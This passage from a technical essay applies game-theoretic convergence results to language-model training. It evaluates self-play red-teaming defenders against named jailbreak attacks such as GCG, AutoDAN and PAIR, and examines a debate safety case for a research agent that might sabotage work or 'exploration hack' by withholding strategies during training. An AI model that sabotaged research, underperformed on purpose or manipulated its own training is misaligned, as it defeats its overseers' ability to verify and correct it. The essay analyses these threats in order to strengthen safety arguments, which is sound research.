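The point they reach is a quantal response equilibrium, at which each action's probability is proportional to exp(v_a/T). It is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the bonus, but usually not of the original game. In matching pennies, the two equilibria coincide because the game is symmetric. Suppose instead that the row player wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. The column player's payoff is the negative of the row player's. At the Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 0.4. With T = 1, the players settle at probabilities of heads of about 0.49 for the row player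 and 0.39 for the column player. An opponent who always shows tails can then hold the row player to an average of 0.02 a round, compared with 0.2 at the Nash equilibrium.

A smaller T brings the resting point closer to equilibrium but weakens the damping. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that no player at a quantal response equilibrium can gain more by changing strategy than the largest T times the logarithm of the largest number of actions. In the example above, this bound is ln 2, or about 0.69.

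Developers can remove the bias by moving the point towards which they regularize. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. If the reference is uniform, the resting point is the same as before, but they can then make that point the new reference and solve the game again. In the example, with T still at 1, the distance from the Nash equilibrium after successive rounds is 0.089, 0.056, 0.036 and 0.023. Once the solution equals its own reference, the penalty's gradient there is zero, so the players are at an equilibrium of the original game. The drawback is that each round requires solving a whole game.

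Developers can instead lower T during training. Cai and colleagues report that the known guarantee for such schedules is a convergence rate of only about t^(−1/4), where t is the number of steps. Fixing a small T from the start is faster, taking about ln(1/ε)/ε steps to come within ε of equilibrium, but developers then have to decide in advance how long they will train.

### How much exploration is enough

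In zero-sum games any positive exploration rate is enough. Other games need more. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a unique equilibrium in any game with N players if every player's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ(N − 1)

where δ is the most that one player's change of action can alter the reward another player gets from any given action. Above this threshold, the pull towards randomness outweighs the influence of all the opponents combined. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for uncoupled rules, because the players converge to a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

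Play can be nearly random at the threshold. If one of a player's two actions earns δ more than the other, then at T = δ(N − 1) the player chooses the better action 73% of the time in a two-player game, 53% with ten players and 50.3% with 100. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In matching pennies, δ is 2, so the theorem requires T above 2.

The theorem allows every player to influence every other. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) studies networks in which each player plays only against its neighbours, with random payoffs that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated between opponents. The exploration needed for stability depended on the number of neighbours, not the total number of players. A ring of 1,000 players, each with two neighbours, should need no more exploration than a much smaller ring, although the theorem's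 threshold would be 999δ. The calculation is exact only as the number of actions goes to infinity, and it assumes that every player has the same number of neighbours. It describes typical random games, so a particular game could behave differently.

Exploration also limits how far play strays when a game is only approximately zero-sum. *Beyond Strict Competition*, by Hussain and colleagues, defines the distance d between two games as the largest difference between them in what any player gains by changing strategy. It shows that if a game with N players and exploration rate T is a distance d from a zero-sum game, play ends up within a divergence of about Nd/T of the zero-sum game's resting point, even if it never settles. In rock-paper-scissors where each player gets 0.05 for a tie, d is 0.05. With T = 0.5, the two players' strategies end up within a total divergence of 0.2 from equal probabilities.

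Forcing convergence can lower rewards. In experiments on Q-learning, Hussain and colleagues found games where the players' total payoff fell as more exploration pushed them towards an equilibrium. This can happen because players in some games, such as Shapley's, earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium.

### Training language models on circular preferences

Developers often train language models on human judgements about which of two responses is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model that gives each response a score. It assumes that the difference between two responses' scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Such scores cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each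 annotator is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the problem as a game. Two policies each respond to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the example, this policy would give each response a third of the time. Developers usually add a penalty of β times the divergence from a reference model to keep the policy from drifting into unnatural text. Since the game is symmetric, they can train a single model against itself.

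Zhou and colleagues' EGPO combines this penalty with extragradient. The model takes a trial update, the judge compares responses with those of the trial model, and the model then makes its real update from its parameters before the trial. With exact gradients, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update. With noisy gradients, the rate stays the same, but the proven bound levels off above zero. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the last iterate can come within ε of the unregularized equilibrium in about 1/ε steps if the reference is uniform and β is small enough.

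These theorems assume a table with a separate parameter for every possible response and a value of η no greater than 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses. With 100 responses and β = 0.1, the divergence is guaranteed to halve about every 1,400 updates. A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million possible two-token responses, so the guaranteed halving would take more than 10 billion updates. Actual training may be much faster, but the theorems do not show this. The method also requires response pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Most of those would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model with extra randomness.

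Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start from policies with shared parameters. They first analyse plain self-play and prove that its last iterate converges when the penalty β is strong enough that βm ≥ G². Here G limits how much the policy changes when its parameters do, and m measures how reliably a policy far from equilibrium has a large gradient. They do not know whether self-play itself needs this condition or only their proof does.

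To avoid the condition, Tiapkin and colleagues add a second penalty that pulls the policy towards a recent version of itself. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round solves a game with both penalties, starting from the previous round's solution. The second penalty regularizes each game strongly enough for self-play to converge. It vanishes once successive solutions agree, so the method ends at the same regularized equilibrium as before. Another method, COMAL, moves the reference model after each round, as in the two-action example above, and aims for the original equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues keep the reference fixed because they want the model to stay close to it.

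The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the rounds with a running average of the network's weights. This average is only a slowly changing anchor, so it does not need to equal the average policy. But the theorem covers only the version with rounds.

| | EGPO | Nash Prox |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the update | A trial step before each real step | A pull towards a running average of past weights |
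| Policies the theorem covers | A table with one parameter per response | Policies with shared parameters, if a large enough gradient accompanies every large error |
| Proven speed for the last iterate | Divergence shrinks by a constant factor per update, down to a noise floor | With varied prompts, about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons for an error of ε |
| Win rate against the starting model | 77% | 94% |
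| Win rate against the closest rival | 51–53% against MPO | 53% against Online DPO |

The rates in the table are for different settings, so they do not show that EGPO is faster. For Nash Prox, halving the error takes about four times as many updates and 16 times as many comparisons, but its theorem accounts for sampling and shared parameters.

The win rates are not comparable either. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters and used the same judge for training and testing. Tiapkin and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters on different data, and tested it with a larger judge not used in training. They left EGPO out of this experiment because they estimated it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. The two methods were compared on a small synthetic problem with a neural network policy, where Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium and EGPO's trial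 step was not enough to stabilise training.

Neither language model experiment measured exploitability, so it is unclear how close the models came to equilibrium. Win rates are a poor substitute for exploitability. Online DPO diverged on the synthetic problem because, according to Tiapkin and colleagues, it was not designed to solve the game. But in their language model experiment, it beat Online IPO, which is designed for the game, in 52.8% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 points.

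It is also unclear how much circular preferences mattered in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues call their judge's preferences non-transitive because the method MPO beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons but had a lower win rate against the starting model. A single score per model can't account for both results, but they don't form a cycle. In their results table, the models can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, with EGPO first, MPO second and the starting model last.

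### Which guarantees survive in a neural network

The link between regret and the average still holds if developers mix whole policies, because expected payoffs are linear in the mixing probabilities, however complicated each network is. But the link is useful only if regret is low, and gradient training does not guarantee that a network will find a good response to its past opponents.

The analysis of look-ahead also carries over in part. Near a fixed point, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the players' combined gradients determine whether extragradient converges, for network weights as well as for probabilities. Farther away, the global rates for zero-sum games do not apply to network weights, because payoffs are not linear in each player's weights. The reduction of Cai and colleagues would still work on the mixing probabilities, but not on the weights, since its subtraction step requires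 linear payoffs.

The entropy and divergence penalties create a unique resting point in the space of policies. A network may be unable to represent that point, or training may stop at other weights where the gradient is zero. Tiapkin and colleagues make an assumption about large gradients to rule out these false resting points, up to an error that reflects the network's limited accuracy. They show that the assumption holds for some families of policies, including those where every change of parameters changes the policy by at least a minimum amount.

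Their own language model does not belong to that family. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small matrices to them. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so the parameters can change while the policy stays the same. The gradient assumption could still hold for such a model, but that would need a separate proof.

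## Safety claims that depend on reaching an equilibrium

A proof that a game is safe at equilibrium applies to a deployed model only if training brought the model to that equilibrium, or close enough to it. Two recent safety arguments for language models depend on this condition. One covers a model that learns to resist attacks by playing against itself, and the other covers a research agent that learns through debate.

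### Why an equilibrium defender is safe

Liu, Jiang and colleagues first released a method called Self-RedTeam in 2025 and describe it in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026). A single language model plays both sides of a red-teaming game. As the attacker, it rewrites a seed request into a prompt meant to cause a mistake, and it then responds to that prompt as the defender. A separate reward model scores the exchange. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. AdvGame, which Anselm Paulus and colleagues introduced in 2025, also trains attackers and defenders together.

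In the theoretical version of the game, an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe.

Suppose the players are at an equilibrium and some prompt gets an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time and reduce the defender's score to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so the defender must already be scoring −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the players are at an equilibrium.

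Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee convergence to one, and they acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The argument still works approximately if neither player can gain more than ε by changing its policy. The defender's expected score is then at least −ε, because refusing everything would score at least 0, and no single prompt can reduce it below −2ε. If safe responses to a prompt score 0, at most a fraction 2ε of the responses to that prompt can be unsafe, or 2% for ε = 0.01.

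"Safe" here means only that the reward model rates the response as safe. If the reward model wrongly rates some kind of harmful answer as safe, a defender at equilibrium may still give answers of that kind.

The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. The defender gains r_harm for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses it for the opposite. With these rewards, every unsafe response scores below zero and every refusal above zero only if r_harm is larger than r_refusal. Otherwise, when the judge labels a prompt benign, the defender could do at least as well by giving a harmful answer as by refusing. Liu and colleagues also add non-zero-sum rewards for correct formatting and for preserving the intent of the seed request. They treat these as penalties that keep the players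 within a permitted set of policies, but the theorem applies exactly only as the penalties become infinitely strong.

Another gap is that the theorem assumes each player can change its policy independently, but in Self-RedTeam both roles share one set of weights, and each update follows the sum of their gradients. Training can stop where those gradients cancel. For example, if the network had one weight, with a gradient of 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, the weight would not change even though each role could still improve. A run that converges therefore need not have reached a Nash equilibrium. In practice, the two roles receive different instructions, so a large network can partly separate them.

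### Safe on average or safe every time

Language models sample their responses, so a prompt's score is an average over the responses it might get. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Self-RedTeam theorem therefore guarantees safety only in expectation.

A defender at a Nash equilibrium can still have an unsafe policy on prompts the attacker never sends. Suppose the attacker can send either of two prompts. The best response to the first is a refusal, worth 0, and the best response to the second is a helpful answer, worth 1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender refuses. If the second prompt were sent, the defender would give the helpful answer half the time and an unsafe one half the time, for an average score of 0. This is an equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt, and the defender loses nothing by its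 policy on that prompt while it is never sent.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. An optimal mixture of responses contains only the best ones, which are at least as good as a refusal, so every response the defender might give is safe.

The stricter guarantee is also harder to reach by training, because a defender learns only from the prompts it receives. A varied attacker helps, though no attacker can cover every prompt. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. This fits Tava's finding that an attacker's range of attacks narrows later when the defender is also learning.

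Wen and colleagues accept that an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. They approximate it by training the defender against a frozen attacker, then the attacker against a frozen defender, and repeating. They also use a separate network for each role, arguing that opposite objectives produce conflicting gradients in a shared network.

### What the trained defenders achieved

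The measured safety gains do not depend on either theorem. Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen and Llama families. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rate of adversarial prompts fell from 74% to 37% on the WildJailbreak benchmark and from 17% to 8% on WildGuardTest. Against a defender trained only on fixed attacks, with the same additional fine-tuning, the rates were 51% and 12%, so self-play helped. Attacks that adapt to the model still worked fairly often. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, succeeded 11% of the time instead of 22%, and X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time instead of 76%.

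Liu and colleagues argue that these gains do not come from exploiting the reward model, because other judges also found improvements. The size of the gain is less certain. They report that the success rate of DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts, fell from 39% to 22% against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Wen and colleagues tested the released version of that model with a different judge, the rate fell only from 32.7% to 32.3%. The difference in judges may explain the discrepancy, or the released model may differ from the one in the paper.

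Wen and colleagues report a larger improvement for MAGIC, from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest, but the judge was the same model that supplied the training rewards. They also ran attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | How it works | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
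| GCG | Uses gradients to find a suffix for the prompt | 44 | 23 | 11 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts | 48 | 30 | 24 |
| PAIR | Rewrites a prompt repeatedly | 44 | 32 | 25 |
| TAP | Searches a tree of rewrites | 64 | 40 | 36 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Discovers and reuses strategies | 75 | 67 | 55 |

None of these attacks would succeed, as judged by the reward model, against a defender at the equilibrium Wen and colleagues describe. Neither defender appears to have reached it. Self-RedTeam's penalty for moving away from the original model is probably too weak to explain the difference. With its coefficient of 0.01 and a reward gap of 1 between safe and unsafe responses, exact optimisation would divide the odds of an unsafe response by e¹⁰⁰.

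Liu and colleagues take the share of harmless responses in training, which stabilised near 100%, as a sign that the defender was moving towards the safe region. But a defender trained alone on fixed attacks also became almost perfectly harmless in training, and they attribute that result to overfitting. A high plateau against the training opponent is therefore weak evidence of an equilibrium. Their runs also stopped after 200 steps. By then the schedule had cut the learning rate to about a third of its initial value, and a lower learning rate tends to flatten a curve on its own.

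The evidence from Wen and colleagues is better, because they tested attacker checkpoints from different stages of training against defender checkpoints from different stages, using 320 seed prompts. The attackers improved early on, but further progress became harder, and the researchers conclude that the game gradually reached an equilibrium. But AutoDAN-Turbo's 55% success rate suggests that the two networks had at most reached a balance with each other, and that a different attacker could still do much better.

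### A defender that cannot cover everything

Suppose there are two types of attack, A and B, and the defender can guard against only one at a time. It covers type A with probability p and type B otherwise, while the attacker uses type A with probability q. An attack succeeds if the defender is covering the other type, which happens with probability

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = ½ − ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

This is matching pennies with payoffs on a different scale. At the equilibrium, p and q are both ½ and half of all attacks succeed. If the players start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 and follow the replicator dynamics, both probabilities swing between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

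The attacker's success rate averages 50% over a cycle, the same as at the equilibrium. It is also 50% at the starting point, because the attacker is using both types equally, but anyone who attacks that checkpoint with type B alone will succeed 90% of the time. If the developers stopped training at a random moment in the cycle, the more effective type would succeed about 78% of the time on average. They could reduce this to 50% by picking a saved checkpoint at random for each conversation.

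The difference can be larger when there are more types of attack. Suppose there are 100 types and the defender can cover any 99 of them. At the equilibrium, each type succeeds 1% of the time, but a cycling defender could leave one type uncovered at any given moment, and attacks of that type would then succeed every time.

A good objection to applying this example to language models is that a language model reads the prompt before responding, while the defender in the example commits itself before it knows which attack is coming. If the model can treat every prompt separately, its behaviour need not cycle. Let s_A and s_B be its probabilities of responding safely to attack types A and B, with a separate parameter for each. Raising s_A improves the defender's score when the attacker uses type A and makes no difference when it uses type B. Exact gradient updates therefore never lower either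 probability, even if the attacker abandons one type. An attacker that looks for the weaker defence also concentrates training on the type that the defender handles less safely.

A cycle can occur only if the defender's responses to different prompts are connected. Shared weights can connect them, because an update that teaches the network to resist type B may weaken its resistance to type A. The wind-farm controllers lost skills as they trained against new adversaries, and a single update changed the Atari agents' preferred actions in many situations.

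A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can have the same effect. If the defender cannot tell some harmful prompts from benign ones, it has to refuse both or answer both. An attacker could exploit refusals by sending benign prompts, then switch to harmful ones once the defender started answering.

Self-RedTeam's design limits both effects. Half of the seed requests are harmful and half are benign, and the attacker loses reward if its rewrite changes a request's category, so it cannot freely shift the balance between the two. Half of the requests also reach the defender unmodified, so it keeps training on plain prompts whatever the attacker does. Liu and colleagues report that the defender improved steadily while the attacker's success declined. The defender therefore seems to have kept most of what it learned, at least over 200 steps, rather than rotating between defences.

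### The convergence claim in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a model that simulates human judgement decides who wins. The argument rests on four claims:

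1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, its error rate does not drift past a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong version of this argument. They present it as a guide to research and list whether training reliably reaches equilibrium among the open questions.

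The equilibrium claim has three parts. First, a pair of realistically sized debaters that would be in equilibrium must exist, which researchers hope to prove mathematically. Second, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, where small changes to a debater's policy would not help that debater. Third, the local equilibrium must be approximately global, so that large changes would not help either.

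As evidence of convergence, they suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. A cycling zero-sum game could pass both checks. In the two-attack example, neither player's average reward improves from one lap to the next, so further training appears to bring no benefit. The outputs can also look reasonable, because at p = 0.9 the defender handles type A attacks well. The long plateaus of a heteroclinic cycle could be even more misleading. Frequent tests against a fixed set of opponents would be more likely to reveal a cycle.

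The evidence that a local equilibrium is global is weaker still. Buhl and colleagues note that equilibria can be computed efficiently in "tabular" Stackelberg games, where every strategy can be listed, but a debate between neural networks is too large for that. They leave open whether gradient descent would find the right equilibrium in realistic time. Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. They also mention poor local optima and models that manipulate their own training, but they do not mention cycling.

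One of their proposed tests for exploration hacking would also help detect a cycle. The developers freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall much, she was probably not holding back a better strategy. In the two-attack example, freezing the defender at p = 0.9 and training the attacker would raise the attacker's success rate from 50% to 90%. The defender would pass the test at p = ½, which it crosses twice in every lap. Passing would be a good result for a developer who deployed that exact checkpoint, but it would not show that training had converged.

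### What prover-estimator debate requires of training

The safety case was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob assigns a probability to each one. Alice then picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. The protocol is meant to stop Alice from winning with a false argument whose flaw neither of them can locate. Bob can counter such an argument by lowering all his probabilities slightly, without finding the flaw.

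The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays a best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate equilibrium where each player's possible gain is below

ε/ρ^(d+1)

Here d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρx. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in this theorem, which the new version corrects.

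This condition can be very strict. In one example, the verdict on a drug follows the majority of studies, two thirds of which support it, and ρ is 4. With d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the theorem then guarantees 95% accuracy only if neither player could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims on all but about 0.004% of questions, and her argument must be stable on all but about 0.004%.

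Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers can use standard training methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, but they do not prove that any such method converges for neural networks. The order of the updates also matters. In matching pennies, if the column player finds a best response before each of the row player's steps, the row player earns −|2p − 1|, where p is its probability of playing heads. The row player therefore moves p towards ½ and then keeps it within about one step of that value, whereas simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards. In a debate between two networks, Alice and Bob, training Bob to a best response before each update to Alice could require a long training run every time.

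They also suggest that developers can use Alice's expected payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. This test is reliable only if Bob is close to playing a best response. Before the first round, the protocol draws "true" or "false" using Bob's probability for the original claim, and pays Alice 1/ρ^(d+1) if the result matches her answer. Suppose the claim is false but Bob gives it a 90% chance of being true. Alice's expected payment is nine times as high if she wrongly answers "true", and she can still earn more later by pointing out that Bob's estimate was too high. Her incentive to answer correctly therefore depends on how good Bob's estimates are at that point in training.

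Another part of their result does not require training to converge. For any fixed Alice, there is a Bob of limited size who can hold her payoff to at most

P/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is the probability that she answers correctly and η is a small error term. Developers could therefore freeze Alice and train Bob as well as they can. If even the best Bob of that size can only hold her payoff to v, then P is at least ρ^(d+1)(v − η), however Alice reached her current policy.

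Small errors in the payoff become large errors in the estimate of P. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the multiplier is 256. If the trained Bob's payoff is 0.001 worse than that of the best possible Bob, developers could overestimate the guaranteed accuracy by 26 percentage points. A smaller η makes the bound tighter, but the size of Bob that the theorem requires grows with 1/η².

### Online training and drift

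Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent during deployment to stop it from drifting. Every answer and action would go through a debate, and developers would update the models every k steps. The models would then face the same pressure to be truthful as in training, even if the questions changed.

But if training was cycling, these updates would continue the cycle during deployment. In the two-attack example, a defender that passed its tests at p = ½ could reach p = 0.9 a quarter of a cycle later, even if the requests it received hadn't changed. Freezing the weights would stop the cycling, but would also remove the protection that the updates provide against changes in the requests.

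A cycle could also undermine the fourth claim, which uses the error rate to estimate how many bad actions the agent can take before its environment resets. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and needs 50 bad ones to sabotage a project. With a constant error rate of 1% and independent errors, it would take about 10 bad actions per run and almost never reach 50. If a cycle instead concentrated the errors in a tenth of the runs, the average rate would still be 1%, but the agent would take about 100 bad actions in each of those runs and nearly always pass the threshold. Buhl and colleagues claim that the error rate stays below a limit throughout deployment, so an average rate would not be enough to support their argument.

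### Evidence that does not depend on convergence

Developers may be able to avoid some of these problems by proving something weaker than convergence. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on regret, which here is the total loss compared with an aligned system. Over T decisions, they give it as roughly

Lk√T + Lε′T

where L is the most harm that a single decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining. The loss per decision is then about Lk/√T + Lε′. With L = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, this is 0.11 after a million decisions and 0.02 after 100 million.

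A regret bound allows the policy to keep cycling as long as the total loss stays low. It therefore suits settings where no small group of mistakes can do much damage, as the safety case assumes. But errors can still cluster in time, and the value of ε′ still comes from the claim that training reached an equilibrium. There is also no general proof that gradient training of neural networks achieves low regret.

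If no prompt can push the defender's average score in the red-teaming game below −δ, the defender is safe to within that margin, whatever state the attacker is in. Developers therefore do not need to show that both players are near an equilibrium. They can freeze the checkpoint they plan to deploy and search for prompts that break it, using new attackers as well as the one from training.

Like any estimate of exploitability, the result depends on the attacker. A developer who tried only GCG against the MAGIC defender would have measured an 11% success rate, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 55% of the time. If 3,000 independent attempts by one attacker all fail, that attacker's true success rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a different attacker could still succeed often. In Go, new adversaries kept beating the defending program even after it had trained against earlier ones for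 nine rounds. The test also applies only to the checkpoint tested, so developers have to repeat it if they continue training.

If the policy will keep changing, developers can instead try to bound the failure rate of every policy that training produces. They would test checkpoints from the whole run and use the worst result, which would be close to 90% in the two-attack example if they saved checkpoints often enough. They would also have to account for the networks between checkpoints. If each of these differed from the nearest checkpoint in at most 2% of its responses to a given attack, its failure rate on that attack could be at most two percentage points higher than that checkpoint's. This approach works best when training follows a regular cycle and the developers have observed at least one full cycle. A chaotic or slowly drifting run could still reach policies unlike any they had tested.

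In small games, the preference graph can sometimes give such a bound without a long simulation. In Shapley's game, players at the Nash equilibrium would land a third of the time in the three cells that the stable cycle avoids. If those cells were the unsafe outcomes, continuing to cycle would be safer than reaching the equilibrium.
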